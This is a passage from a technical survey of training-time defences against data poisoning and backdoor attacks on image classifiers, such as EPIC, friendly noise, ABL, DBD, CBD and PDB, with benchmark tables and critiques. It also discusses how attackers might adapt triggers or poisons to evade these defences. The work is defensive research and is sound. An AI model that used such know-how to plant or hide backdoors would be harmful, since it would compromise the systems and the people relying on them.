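| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
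| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

The last column matters most in practice, since a defender can't know which attack to simulate. Simulating gradient matching also defended well against the other attacks, and when the victim trained only the last layer, it worked better than simulating the actual attack. Geiping and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal representations. The defended network assigned poisoned pictures near the target to the target's true class, as if they were mislabelled members of it.

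Against gradient matching, this protection lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and raised training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours. A smaller poison part reduces these drawbacks but also weakens the protection. Against Bullseye Polytope with only the last layer trained, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials at $s = 0.25$, 70% at $s = 0.5$ and 10% at $s = 0.75$. In the same test, two methods that filter the dataset stopped every attack and kept accuracy above 91%, but Geiping and colleagues had supplied the exact number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know.

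Larger amounts of poison weaken the defence gradually. The attack's success against the defended network rose roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate, up to 10% of CIFAR-10. At 10%, the attacker has altered every picture in one class. Even at that rate, the defended network did better than an undefended one.

### When the simulation is wrong

All the attacks in the table make slight changes across a whole picture. Against visible patches, the choice of simulation mattered a great deal. Geiping and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the training pictures. When the defender trained with patches of random noise, attack success fell from 70% to 30% if the attacker's patch was a noisy checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% if it was the Firefox browser's logo.

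Patches cut from other training pictures worked against both the checkerboard and the logo, with attack success rates of about 26%, and barely reduced accuracy or added time. This is CutMix, a standard way of varying training data. Searching for the most damaging patch at each step follows the nested objective more closely, but it took six hours and the attack still succeeded 63% of the time with the checkerboard and 80% with the logo.

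### EPIC: dropping isolated examples

Simulating an attack at every step is slow, and it treats every training example as possible poison. To find which poisons do the damage, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested subsets of the 500 poisons in a gradient-matching attack. About 8% of them, or 40 images, were enough for the attack to succeed against a network trained from scratch. They call these the effective poisons. When the victim trained only the last layer, about 90% of the Bullseye Polytope poisons were effective, because they had to match a much shorter gradient.

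An effective poison might be a slightly altered picture of a dog that produces almost the same gradient as a mislabelled frog. This is possible only if the loss changes steeply close to the original picture, which is true of few pictures. Early in training, the gradient of an effective poison moves away from the other gradients in its class. Each poison starts from a different picture and takes a different path towards the target's gradient, so the effective poisons don't resemble one another either. The ineffective ones stay in larger groups within their class.

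Poison gradients can resemble the target's gradient without resembling each other. Suppose each of 40 poison gradients has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient and they are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them then have a cosine of only 0.09 with each other, but their sum has a cosine of about 0.89 with the target's gradient because the unrelated parts largely cancel. Poisons can therefore be effective together even when each one's gradient is isolated from the others.

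EPIC (Effective Poison Identification) first trains normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 passes through the data. Then, within each class, it selects a set $S$ of medoids, which are examples chosen so that every other example has one with a similar gradient nearby:

$$\min_{S}\ \sum_{i}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_j(\theta)\rVert_2 .$$

Finding the best set of medoids is computationally intractable, so a greedy algorithm adds one example at a time. It compares gradients only at the input to the last layer, which takes little more computation than the loss itself. Each example is then assigned to its nearest medoid, and EPIC drops every medoid that has no other examples assigned to it. Training continues on the remaining examples, and the procedure repeats every few passes through the data.

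CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures per class, and the mildest setting selects 500 medoids from each. A medoid that represents only itself is a picture whose gradient is far from all the others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, many of the effective poisons didn't have extreme loss or confidence, so looking for high loss or low confidence would have identified them much less well than looking for isolated gradients.

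### What EPIC's guarantee assumes

Yang and colleagues prove that training still works after the deletions. With step size $\alpha$, the loss after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\ \le\ (1-\alpha\mu)^t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)+\frac{2\rho G-\rho^2}{2\mu},$$

where $\rho$ is the most that dropping examples changes the gradient's length and $G$ is the greatest length the gradient can have. The constant $\mu$ comes from an assumption that $\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2\ge\mu\mathcal{L}$ throughout the region where training takes place. In other words, the gradient can't vanish until the loss reaches zero, so training can't get stuck. Deep networks don't satisfy this everywhere, but Yang and colleagues argue that they probably do after the first few passes, when EPIC begins to drop examples.

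The first term shrinks to zero, leaving the second. Under the assumptions, the loss cannot exceed $G^2/2\mu$. If the deletions change the gradient's length by up to a tenth of $G$, the second term is 19% of that maximum, so even a modest change leaves a loose bound. More importantly, the theorem bounds only the training loss, not the attack's success.

### EPIC's results

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC against gradient matching on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 in which no colour value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. After 200 passes through the data, the attack had succeeded against 45% of undefended networks and 1% of those trained with EPIC. EPIC lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3%. Against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor built on gradient matching, it cut attack success from 78.5% to 11.6% and lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 88.3%. When only the last layer was trained,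 it cut Bullseye Polytope's success from 86% to 1% without lowering accuracy.

The number of medoids sets the trade-off between accuracy and protection. Against gradient matching, selecting 10%, 20% and 30% of the data as medoids gave accuracies of 92.5%, 89.7% and 87.1%, with attack success rates of 2.3%, 1.0% and 0.7%. Selecting 10% already provided most of the protection.

An attacker who knows about EPIC would try to produce effective poisons whose gradients form a group. Yang and colleagues expect this to take too much computation to be practical, but they didn't test it. They also leave open whether choosing the starting pictures carefully would help the attacker.

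### Friendly noise

The steep loss around effective poisons suggests another defence, since a second small change to the picture may undo the attacker's. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, found that the network's output varied unusually strongly around poisoned pictures. Random noise would disturb the poisons, but enough of it also makes ordinary pictures harder to learn. They therefore compute, for each picture $x_i$, the largest noise that leaves the network's prediction nearly unchanged:

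$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2 .$$

The first term measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the noise is added. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards larger noise, and $\zeta$ limits the change to any colour value. The solution puts most of the noise in parts of the picture where it has little effect on the network's predictions.

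The noise must be computed after the network has learned enough to make meaningful predictions but before the attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues compute it once, after five passes through the data. They then add it to the picture each time it is used in training, along with fresh random noise that also covers the sensitive parts. Each kind of noise can change a pixel's value by at most 16 out of 255. Noise computed with a small network of an older design also protected a ResNet-18, which reduces the computation needed for large models.

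Against gradient matching with changes of up to 16 steps, the combination reduced attack success from 75% to 0%, and accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. But it isn't clear how much the optimised noise contributed. Optimised noise alone, at twice the strength, left attack success at 10%. Uniform random noise alone, also at twice the strength, matched the combination, with 0% attack success and 91.6% accuracy. Optimisation helped more with other kinds of random noise, which lowered accuracy by about four points without it.

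Other attacks succeeded more often. MetaPoison succeeded in 20% of trials, down from 45%. When the victim trained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 35% and Poison Frogs in 30%, both down from 100%. In that setting, accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. Liu and colleagues designed the method for small changes and leave visible ones, such as patches, to inspection and filtering.

They also argue that an attacker can't prepare for the random part, because a picture with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible patterns of even the simplest noise. This count overstates the difficulty, since the attacker only needs poisons that work on average, and a sample of noise patterns may be enough to find them. In their test, Sleeper Agent succeeded against 21.5% of triggered pictures normally and about 31% after the attacker prepared for the noise. Because the results lie within the margins of error,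 they conclude that the adapted attack fails, but margins of eight or nine points could also hide a real improvement.

### The three methods on one attack

Gradient matching with changes of up to 16 steps is the best test the studies share. Yang and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data and Liu and colleagues for 80, each on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy. Times are for the longer runs.

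| Defence | 40 passes | 80 passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 92.0% | 75% / 93.5% | – |
| Simulated poison, $s=0.5$ | 10% / 90.6% | 10% / 92.8% | 3 h 41 min |
| Simulated poison, $s=0.75$ | 0% / 88.0% | 0% / 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 10% / 91.2% | 0% / 90.0% | 48 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 0% / 89.1% | – | – |
| Friendly and random noise | – | 0% / 91.5% | 37 min |

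All three can stop the attack while lowering accuracy by a few points, whereas DP-SGD in the longer test left success at 5% and reduced accuracy to 75.7%. The differences among the three are too small to rank them by protection. With 20 trials, each success adds five percentage points, and a method that lets through 14% of attacks would still record no successes about one time in twenty. EPIC and friendly noise are clearly faster, however. The same three researchers designed both of those methods and ran both comparisons.

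EPIC and friendly noise again performed similarly against Sleeper Agent. Liu and colleagues measured 24% attack success and 89.6% accuracy for EPIC with 10% medoids, and 22% attack success and 89.8% accuracy for friendly noise. With 20% medoids, EPIC reduced attack success to 9%, but accuracy fell to 86.2%.

### EPIC in other hands

EPIC has done worse in tests by other researchers. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, applied it while adapting a pretrained network with just 50 pictures per class, 14% of them poisoned. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to between 70% and 74% at the two milder settings, and to 33% or less at the strictest. Yang and colleagues had seen no loss of accuracy when they adapted a network, but they had retrained its last layer on the full set of 50,000 pictures it had already learned from, so they could lose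 far more pictures without harm than a defender with only 500.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that when they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with gradient-matching poisons, EPIC dropped about 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Dropping 20,000 pictures at random would have removed about 200 poisons. Yet EPIC cut attack success from 75–100% to 5–10%, and poisons changed by up to 22 steps did no better against it than those changed by up to 8. EPIC could remove so few poisons and still reduce attack success this much if only about 40 poisons are effective and the rest sit in large groups that it keeps, as Yang and colleagues maintain. Han and colleagues didn't check whether the poisons EPIC removed were the effective ones.

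In those experiments, accuracy fell from about 95% to 88%. The deletions probably don't explain the whole drop, because a filter that removed little more than 200 pictures also lowered accuracy by about five points.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, EPIC did not reduce the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack, which was 30% with or without it. EPIC also lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%. Yang and colleagues had reported that EPIC cut attack success from 40% to 0% on the same dataset, but they ran only ten trials.

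Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, compares each picture with 22 that the defender has verified, including two known poisons. Against gradient matching, it removed fewer than 900 pictures, including at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, and kept attack success at 5% or below. A defender who has already caught two poisons can evidently do much better with SAGE than with EPIC, which starts without any known poisons.

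### Purifying the pictures instead

Friendly noise alters pictures to break the poison. Data purification does the same before training starts, and then trains the classifier in the usual way. In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use generative models, which learn what natural pictures look like. One version trains a network to give each picture an energy $U(x)$, which is low for natural pictures and tends to be higher for poisoned ones. It then changes the picture in about 150 small steps,

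$$x\ \leftarrow\ x-\delta\,\nabla U(x)+\sqrt{2\delta}\,z,$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $z$ is fresh random noise. The gradient term makes the picture more natural, and the noise helps to erase the attacker's pattern. After about 150 steps, a poisoned picture is closer to the clean original than to its poisoned version. The other version uses a diffusion model, which partly covers the picture with noise and then reconstructs it. Bhat and colleagues found this one better suited to larger perturbations, whereas the energy-based version generally preserved accuracy better.

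Both need many steps for each picture. *PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces these steps with a single pass through a network that encodes the picture using a vocabulary of 512 learned codes and reconstructs it from them. This mostly removes slight perturbations. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy from the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned.

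| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope, all layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44% / 94.9% | 46% / 89.8% |
| EPIC | 10% / 85.1% | 27% / 82.2% | 42% / 82.0% |
| Friendly noise | 0% / 91.2% | 8.3% / 91.0% | 8% / 87.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% | 0% / 90.4% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% / 93.0% | 1.4% / 92.9% | 0% / 87.5% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% | 0% / 91.5% |
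| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% | 0% / 91.4% |

Branch and colleagues include several of PureGen's designers, so their comparison is an independent test of EPIC and friendly noise but not of purification. It also slightly favors PureVQ-GAN against Narcissus, because PureVQ-GAN is designed to purify test pictures too, which may damage the trigger itself. Friendly noise worked well except against Narcissus. That attack's average success rate was 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so at least one trigger must have worked far more often. EPIC barely affected Bullseye Polytope, although Yang and colleagues had reported that it stopped the attack completely when all layers were retrained.

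JPEG compression, the ordinary way to shrink picture files, most weakens the case for the more elaborate methods. It discards fine detail and requires no training, yet it matched friendly noise against gradient matching and beat it on the other two attacks. Bhat and colleagues also found that it often outperformed EPIC and friendly noise. These results fit Liu and colleagues' explanation that the attacker's alterations are fragile, but they also suggest that these attacks are an easy test for any defence that changes the pictures. Gradient matching survives random crops and flips because its designers included them when computing the poisons. Branch and colleagues report no test against an attacker who prepares for compression or purification in the same way.

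## Can training isolate poisoned examples as it runs?

EPIC looks for pictures whose gradients resemble few others. Backdoor examples usually have gradients similar to each other's, because they share a trigger and a label. The network therefore learns them together, often before the ordinary pictures. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern in a training-time defence called ABL, which needs no clean set.

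### Fast learning and a single target class

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures separately. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean pictures fell much more slowly. The more successful the attack, the faster the network learned it. For BadNets, learning also sped up as the poisoning rate rose. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs many more poisoned examples.

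ABL also assumes that the trigger always leads to one target class. If so, the defender can break the link between trigger and label using a small sample of poisoned images, without finding the rest.

Deleting the pictures with the lowest loss after a few passes misses some poisoned pictures, because their loss is still high at that point. Fifty or a hundred of these are enough for some attacks, such as Trojan, which uses a patch computed to activate chosen neurons, and Dynamic, which gives each picture its own trigger. If the defender waits for more than about 20 passes, many clean pictures have a low loss too.

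### ABL step by step

ABL therefore changes the loss function to keep the two groups apart. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. For the first 20 passes, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i,\qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

An example with a loss of 1.2 is above the threshold $\gamma = 0.5$, so the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. If the loss is 0.2, the sign is negative and training raises it towards 0.5.

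The rule applies to clean and poisoned pictures alike, but Li and colleagues explain that the loss on poisoned pictures drops too fast for the rule to hold it, whereas the loss on clean pictures stays near the threshold. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%, taking the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss after 20 passes. With normal training, 26% of those pictures were poisoned, and with the rule, all of them were. Flooding, an older technique against overfitting, replaces $\ell$ by $|\ell-b|+b$ for some constant $b$. It separated the examples about as well, as expected, because the two formulas have the same gradient when applied to a single example with $b=\gamma$.

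After 20 passes, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. Call this set $\hat D_b$ and the remaining pictures $\hat D_c$. At a poisoning rate of 10%, at least 4,500 poisoned pictures are still in $\hat D_c$. To remove their effect as well, ABL minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{late}}=\frac{1}{|\hat D_c|}\sum_{i\in\hat D_c}\ell_i\;-\;\frac{1}{|\hat D_b|}\sum_{i\in\hat D_b}\ell_i .$$

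The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated pictures. This is gradient ascent, and here no threshold stops it.

The formula averages each set separately, so each of the 500 isolated pictures counts 99 times as much as each of the other 49,500. The 4,500 poisoned pictures that ABL missed make up only an eleventh of the larger set. If all poisoned pictures have similar gradients, the push to forget the trigger is therefore about 11 times as strong as the push to learn it.

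In their experiments, after ABL had isolated its 500 pictures, Li and colleagues trained normally for 60 more passes on the whole dataset, poison included, to recover accuracy. They unlearned only in the last 20 passes, with steps a thousandth as large as at the start. In practice, ABL therefore lets the network learn the backdoor and removes it afterwards, although the formulas suggest that unlearning begins as soon as the pictures are isolated.

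### How well ABL works

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. The comparison favors ABL because Li and colleagues used random crops and flips in its 60 middle passes but not when training the undefended networks.

Attack success stayed highest, at 29.81%, for a composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, compared with 18.46% for Dynamic and 16.23% for Blend. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate because its trigger mixes with the background and because clean pictures can contain similar patterns.

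They also varied the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data. The table gives attack success after ABL.

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

When 70% of the training pictures are poisoned, ABL no longer stops Blend or Dynamic, though Li and colleagues note that nobody should train on such a dataset. Isolating more pictures lowers attack success but makes the network unlearn more clean pictures. Li and colleagues found that isolating less than 5% worked reasonably well.

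When nothing is poisoned, ABL still isolates 500 pictures and unlearns them. Li and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.12% to 88.41%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured almost the same drop, from 89.14% to 88.49%, in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*. But Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report in *TARE* that ABL destroyed 41 of 50 networks trained with at most ten poisoned pictures.

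### Does gradient ascent remove the backdoor?

To test the unlearning step separately, Li and colleagues used ABL to isolate suspicious pictures in a dataset poisoned with BadNets, then tried other ways of dealing with them. The table shows attack success when they isolated 20% and 1% of the data. For gradient ascent, they give the result from isolating 1% in both comparisons.

| Treatment | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
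|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated pictures | 30.2% | 99.98% |
| Relabel them with a network trained on the rest | 21.3% | 100% |
| Discard them and fine-tune all layers on the rest | 99.1% | 100% |
| Discard them and train a new network on the rest | 11.2% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | – | 3.0% |

With 20% of the data isolated, a defender could discard it and train a new network with 86.0% accuracy, about the same as ABL's 86.1%. With 1% isolated, every alternative failed because thousands of poisoned pictures remained in the training data. Gradient ascent can remove the effect of poison that the defender hasn't found, although this experiment covers only one attack on one dataset.

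Gradient ascent also worked without the poisoned training data. Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with 500 clean pictures. This method searches a trained network for a pattern that makes it assign pictures to one class. They then used gradient ascent to make the network unlearn the patterns they found. Attack success fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3% for four attacks. Accuracy hardly changed for BadNets but fell from 84.2% to 80.5% for SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a faint wave pattern.

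Gradient ascent on backdoor examples has spread beyond image classifiers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes it as a common way to unlearn backdoors in language models.

### Learning features before labels

ABL first has to find some poisoned pictures. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, instead tried to prevent the network from linking the trigger to a label at all. Their method is called decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD).

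They compared how networks represent poisoned pictures internally. After ordinary training with labels, the poisoned pictures formed a cluster of their own. After training without labels, each poisoned picture lay close to clean pictures of its true class. Huang and colleagues concluded that the backdoor forms mostly because ordinary training learns features and labels together. DBD separates the two:

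1. Remove all labels and train the convolutional layers by self-supervised learning. The method they used, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to represent them alike. The alterations also damage many triggers.
2. Freeze these layers and train the final layers on all the labelled pictures. Rank the pictures by loss.
3. Keep the labels of the half with the lowest loss, discard the other labels, and fine-tune the whole network by semi-supervised learning, which also makes use of unlabelled pictures.

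In Huang and colleagues' method, a low loss suggests that an example is clean, whereas in ABL it suggests that the example is poisoned. After label-free training, a picture of a truck with the trigger and the label "bird" still has features similar to those of other trucks, so the false label is hard for the final layers to fit and the loss stays high. Huang and colleagues widened the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples by using a loss function designed for noisy labels. They don't need to identify every poisoned picture, as long as the low-loss half they keep contains very few.

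On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DBD reduced attack success from 100% to 0.96% for BadNets, from 98.25% to 1.73% for Blend and from 98.64% to 0.39% for WaNet. Accuracy fell by two to three points. DP-SGD, tuned to its best settings, reached only 44% accuracy against BadNets, and 14.6% of attacks still succeeded. DBD also kept the success rate of the label-consistent attack, a clean-label backdoor, below 0.4%, though accuracy fell by up to five points.

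Most of the protection comes from learning the features without labels. When Huang and colleagues used features from ordinary training but kept the other steps, BadNets again succeeded 100% of the time. When they learned the features without labels and trained the final layers in the ordinary way, the attack succeeded 5.2% of the time, but accuracy was only 82.3%. The semi-supervised step brought accuracy back to 92.4%.

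An attacker could look for a trigger that makes poisoned pictures cluster even when the network trains without labels. Huang and colleagues optimised such a trigger on a network they had trained this way, and let it cover the whole picture. It succeeded 99.70% of the time against ordinary training and 1.02% of the time against DBD. They think it failed against DBD because the defender's network started from different random weights and learned different features. Their test doesn't rule out that a trigger optimised to work on many networks at once could succeed.

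### Training one network to avoid another's shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues keep ABL's premise that networks learn backdoors quickly but drop its unlearning step. In their causal account of the attack, the attacker adds a trigger to the picture and chooses the label, which creates an association between trigger and label that has nothing to do with what the picture shows. Their method, CBD (causality-inspired backdoor defence), trains one network to capture this association and another to avoid it.

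The first network, $f_B$, trains normally on the poisoned dataset but stops after about five passes. By then its loss on backdoor examples is nearly zero, while it still gets many clean pictures wrong. CBD freezes $f_B$ and trains a new network, $f_C$, in which each example has the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\ell(f_B(x),y)}{\ell(f_B(x),y)+\ell(f_C(x),y)} .$$

Suppose a poisoned picture has a loss of 0.01 on $f_B$ and 2 on $f_C$. Its weight is 0.005, so it hardly affects the new network. A clean picture with a loss of 1.5 on $f_B$ and 0.5 on $f_C$ has a weight of 0.75. Every picture stays in the dataset, and the weights change as $f_C$ learns.

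CBD also makes the two networks' internal representations independent. A third, smaller network learns to tell whether a representation from $f_B$ and one from $f_C$ come from the same picture. $f_C$ is trained to make that task as hard as possible, so that its representation contains little of what $f_B$ picked up. A further penalty keeps the representation small, which discourages $f_C$ from storing irrelevant detail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that $f_B$ may also learn some genuine features, and $f_C$ can lose useful information by avoiding them.

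Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, CBD cut average attack success from 99.65% to 1.60%, with accuracy of 87.00%, compared with 85.14% without a defence. On unpoisoned data, accuracy fell from 89.14% to 88.95%. Training took 11% to 14% longer than normal. Even when half the dataset was poisoned, attack success stayed below 9% for all four attacks tested. WaNet had the highest success rate against CBD on CIFAR-10, at 4.24%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its subtle warping is harder for $f_B$ to capture.

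If $f_B$ doesn't learn the backdoor in its few passes, CBD has nothing to avoid. Li and colleagues had already noted that an attacker might get round ABL by keeping the loss on poisoned examples high, but they didn't know how to do this without controlling training. Zhang and colleagues tried adding noise to BadNets pictures. They optimised the noise to slow down learning and changed no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded 99.62% of the time without a defence and 4.31% with CBD. They attribute its failure to the noise losing its effect on a newly initialised network. A backdoor that the defender's network does learn slowly would therefore be a harder test of CBD.

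### Planting a second backdoor

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, argue that more sophisticated attacks may break the assumptions that earlier defences use to identify poisoned examples. In their method, PDB, the defender plants another backdoor, strong enough to override the attacker's, and activates it on every input, without trying to identify the poisoned examples.

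PDB needs a clean set, which in their experiments equals 10% of the training data. The defender adds a trigger $\Delta_1$ to each clean picture and moves its label on by one, so $h(y)=(y+1)\bmod K$ for $K$ classes. The trigger is a patch with a pixel value of 2, although real pictures only have values between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't reproduce it in an ordinary picture. The network then trains on the poisoned dataset $D$ and the altered clean set $D_{\text{cl}}$ together:

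$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{cl}}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\Delta_1),h(y)\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta(\tau(x\oplus\Delta_1)),h(y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\oplus$ means adding the trigger, and $\tau$ adds a little random noise, which strengthens the defender's backdoor. Training also uses each altered picture five times in every pass.

When the network is in use, the defender adds the patch to every incoming picture and subtracts one from the class number the network predicts. Suppose cats are class 3. The network predicts class 4 for a cat with the patch, and the defender converts this to 3. If the picture also contains the attacker's trigger and the defender's backdoor dominates, the result is still 3 rather than the attacker's target, class 0.

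Wei and colleagues tested PDB against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. It reduced average attack success from 95.03% to 0.71%, and accuracy from 92.89% to 91.36%. In tests with three attacks at rates from 1% to 40%, attack success never exceeded 1.9%. Training took 1,853 seconds, about twice as long as normal.

These attack success rates are hard to interpret because of the shift in labels. If the attacker's backdoor dominated, the network would output 0 and the defender would convert this to 9. The picture would still have the wrong label, but the attack would count as a failure because 9 isn't the attacker's target. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that triggered pictures receive their correct labels. Wei and colleagues have more direct evidence that PDB suppresses the attacker's backdoor. In a network poisoned with BadNets, adding the patch greatly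 reduced the changes that the attacker's trigger caused in the neurons' outputs.

They also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and used triggers of up to 10 by 10 pixels and poisoning rates of up to 30%. Attack success stayed below 1%, but these attackers did not account for the shift in labels.

PDB doesn't remove the attacker's backdoor, so anyone who runs the network without the defender's patch is using a backdoored model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), which classes both PDB and ABL as proactive methods, points out that such methods get their better results by assuming a stronger defender.

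### Two comparisons that disagree

Two studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Wei and colleagues, tested ABL and DBD alongside their own methods and had five attacks in common. Zhang and colleagues used a WideResNet, a small network like the one in ABL's original tests, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Wei and colleagues used a variant of ResNet-18 and poisoned 5%. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy.

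| Attack | ABL, Zhang and colleagues | ABL, Wei and colleagues | DBD, Zhang and colleagues | DBD, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.1% / 86.3% | 0% / 84.1% | 1.8% / 86.9% | 2.1% / 87.7% |
| Blend | 14.6% / 85.0% | 0% / 65.8% | 5.1% / 86.8% | 99.99% / 75.0% |
| SIG | 0.4% / 88.1% | 0% / 46.1% | 0.4% / 87.5% | 95.6% / 74.9% |
| Trojan | 3.9% / 87.3% | 100% / 18.6% | 3.8% / 87.3% | 100% / 72.3% |
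| WaNet | 22.2% / 75.7% | 95.2% / 69.5% | 5.9% / 84.6% | 9.9% / 72.2% |

In the study by Wei and colleagues, ABL either removed the backdoor completely or hardly affected it. Against the Trojan attack, it destroyed the network's accuracy but left the backdoor intact. This would happen if ABL had isolated and unlearned clean pictures, though Wei and colleagues don't report which pictures it isolated. Accuracy sometimes collapsed even when attack success fell to zero. Gradient ascent weakens whatever the network learned from the isolated pictures, so its results depend on how accurately the defender has isolated the poison.

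DBD's result against Blend may depend on the strength of the trigger. Huang and colleagues mixed in the second image at 10%, whereas Wei and colleagues used 20%. A stronger pattern across the whole picture is more likely to survive random crops and colour changes, and if it does, the network could learn it even without labels. No experiment has separated this effect from the differences in network and settings.

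DBD is also slow, taking 8,351 seconds in the tests by Wei and colleagues, more than four times as long as ABL or PDB. On Tiny ImageNet, with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, ABL left average attack success at 98.5%, while PDB reduced it from 99.6% to zero.

### Later ways to divide the data

ABL chooses its suspicious pictures once, after a fixed number of passes. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao et al. (2023) maintain a clean pool and a polluted pool and update both throughout training. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes two more extensions. Progressive Isolation (2024) gradually reduces the number of clean pictures isolated by mistake, and Mind Control through Causal Inference (2025) uses a causal model to separate triggers from the true classes.

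*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* also describes confusion training, which makes the ordinary task impossible to learn. The defender trains on the poisoned dataset while mixing in batches of clean pictures with random labels. The random labels destroy the link between normal features and labels but don't affect the link between the trigger and its target, because no picture in those batches has the trigger. If the network still predicts a training picture's given label, the defender treats that picture as poisoned.

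*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) introduces HARVEY, which reverses ABL's unlearning by training a reference network to learn the suspected poison and unlearn the suspected clean data. After each round, HARVEY uses the reference network's loss to divide the dataset again. The division becomes more accurate as the network gets better at the backdoor and worse at everything else. The defender then removes the poisoned examples and trains the final model. Unlike ABL, HARVEY doesn't isolate a fixed share of the data.

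Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, look for clean pictures instead of poisoned ones. They build a coreset, a smaller set that stands in for the whole dataset, and train the final network on it. Their method assumes that poisoned examples are rarer than clean ones and that the network is more certain about them. It adds up the network's uncertainty about each picture during training and selects pictures with a high total. In every pass, the network also unlearns the selected pictures so that it doesn't become certain about them too. They report consistent protection with a negligible effect on accuracy.

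*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) combines CBD's two networks as branches of one model. A shortcut branch learns the backdoor, and the original branch learns the ordinary task. On CIFAR-10, attack success quickly fell to 0% in the original branch during training but stayed at 100% in the shortcut branch. The method had to separate both the branches' internal features and their predictions. Separating only the features failed against every attack because the final layers could still adapt to the backdoor, and separating only the predictions failed against complex attacks such as WaNet.

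## Why might removing neurons remove a backdoor?

If training has left the backdoor and the ordinary task in different neurons, a defender can remove the backdoor by deleting its neurons. The defender can do this to a finished network, when it is too late to separate the two during training. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) based a defence on this possibility, and later pruning methods built on that defence.

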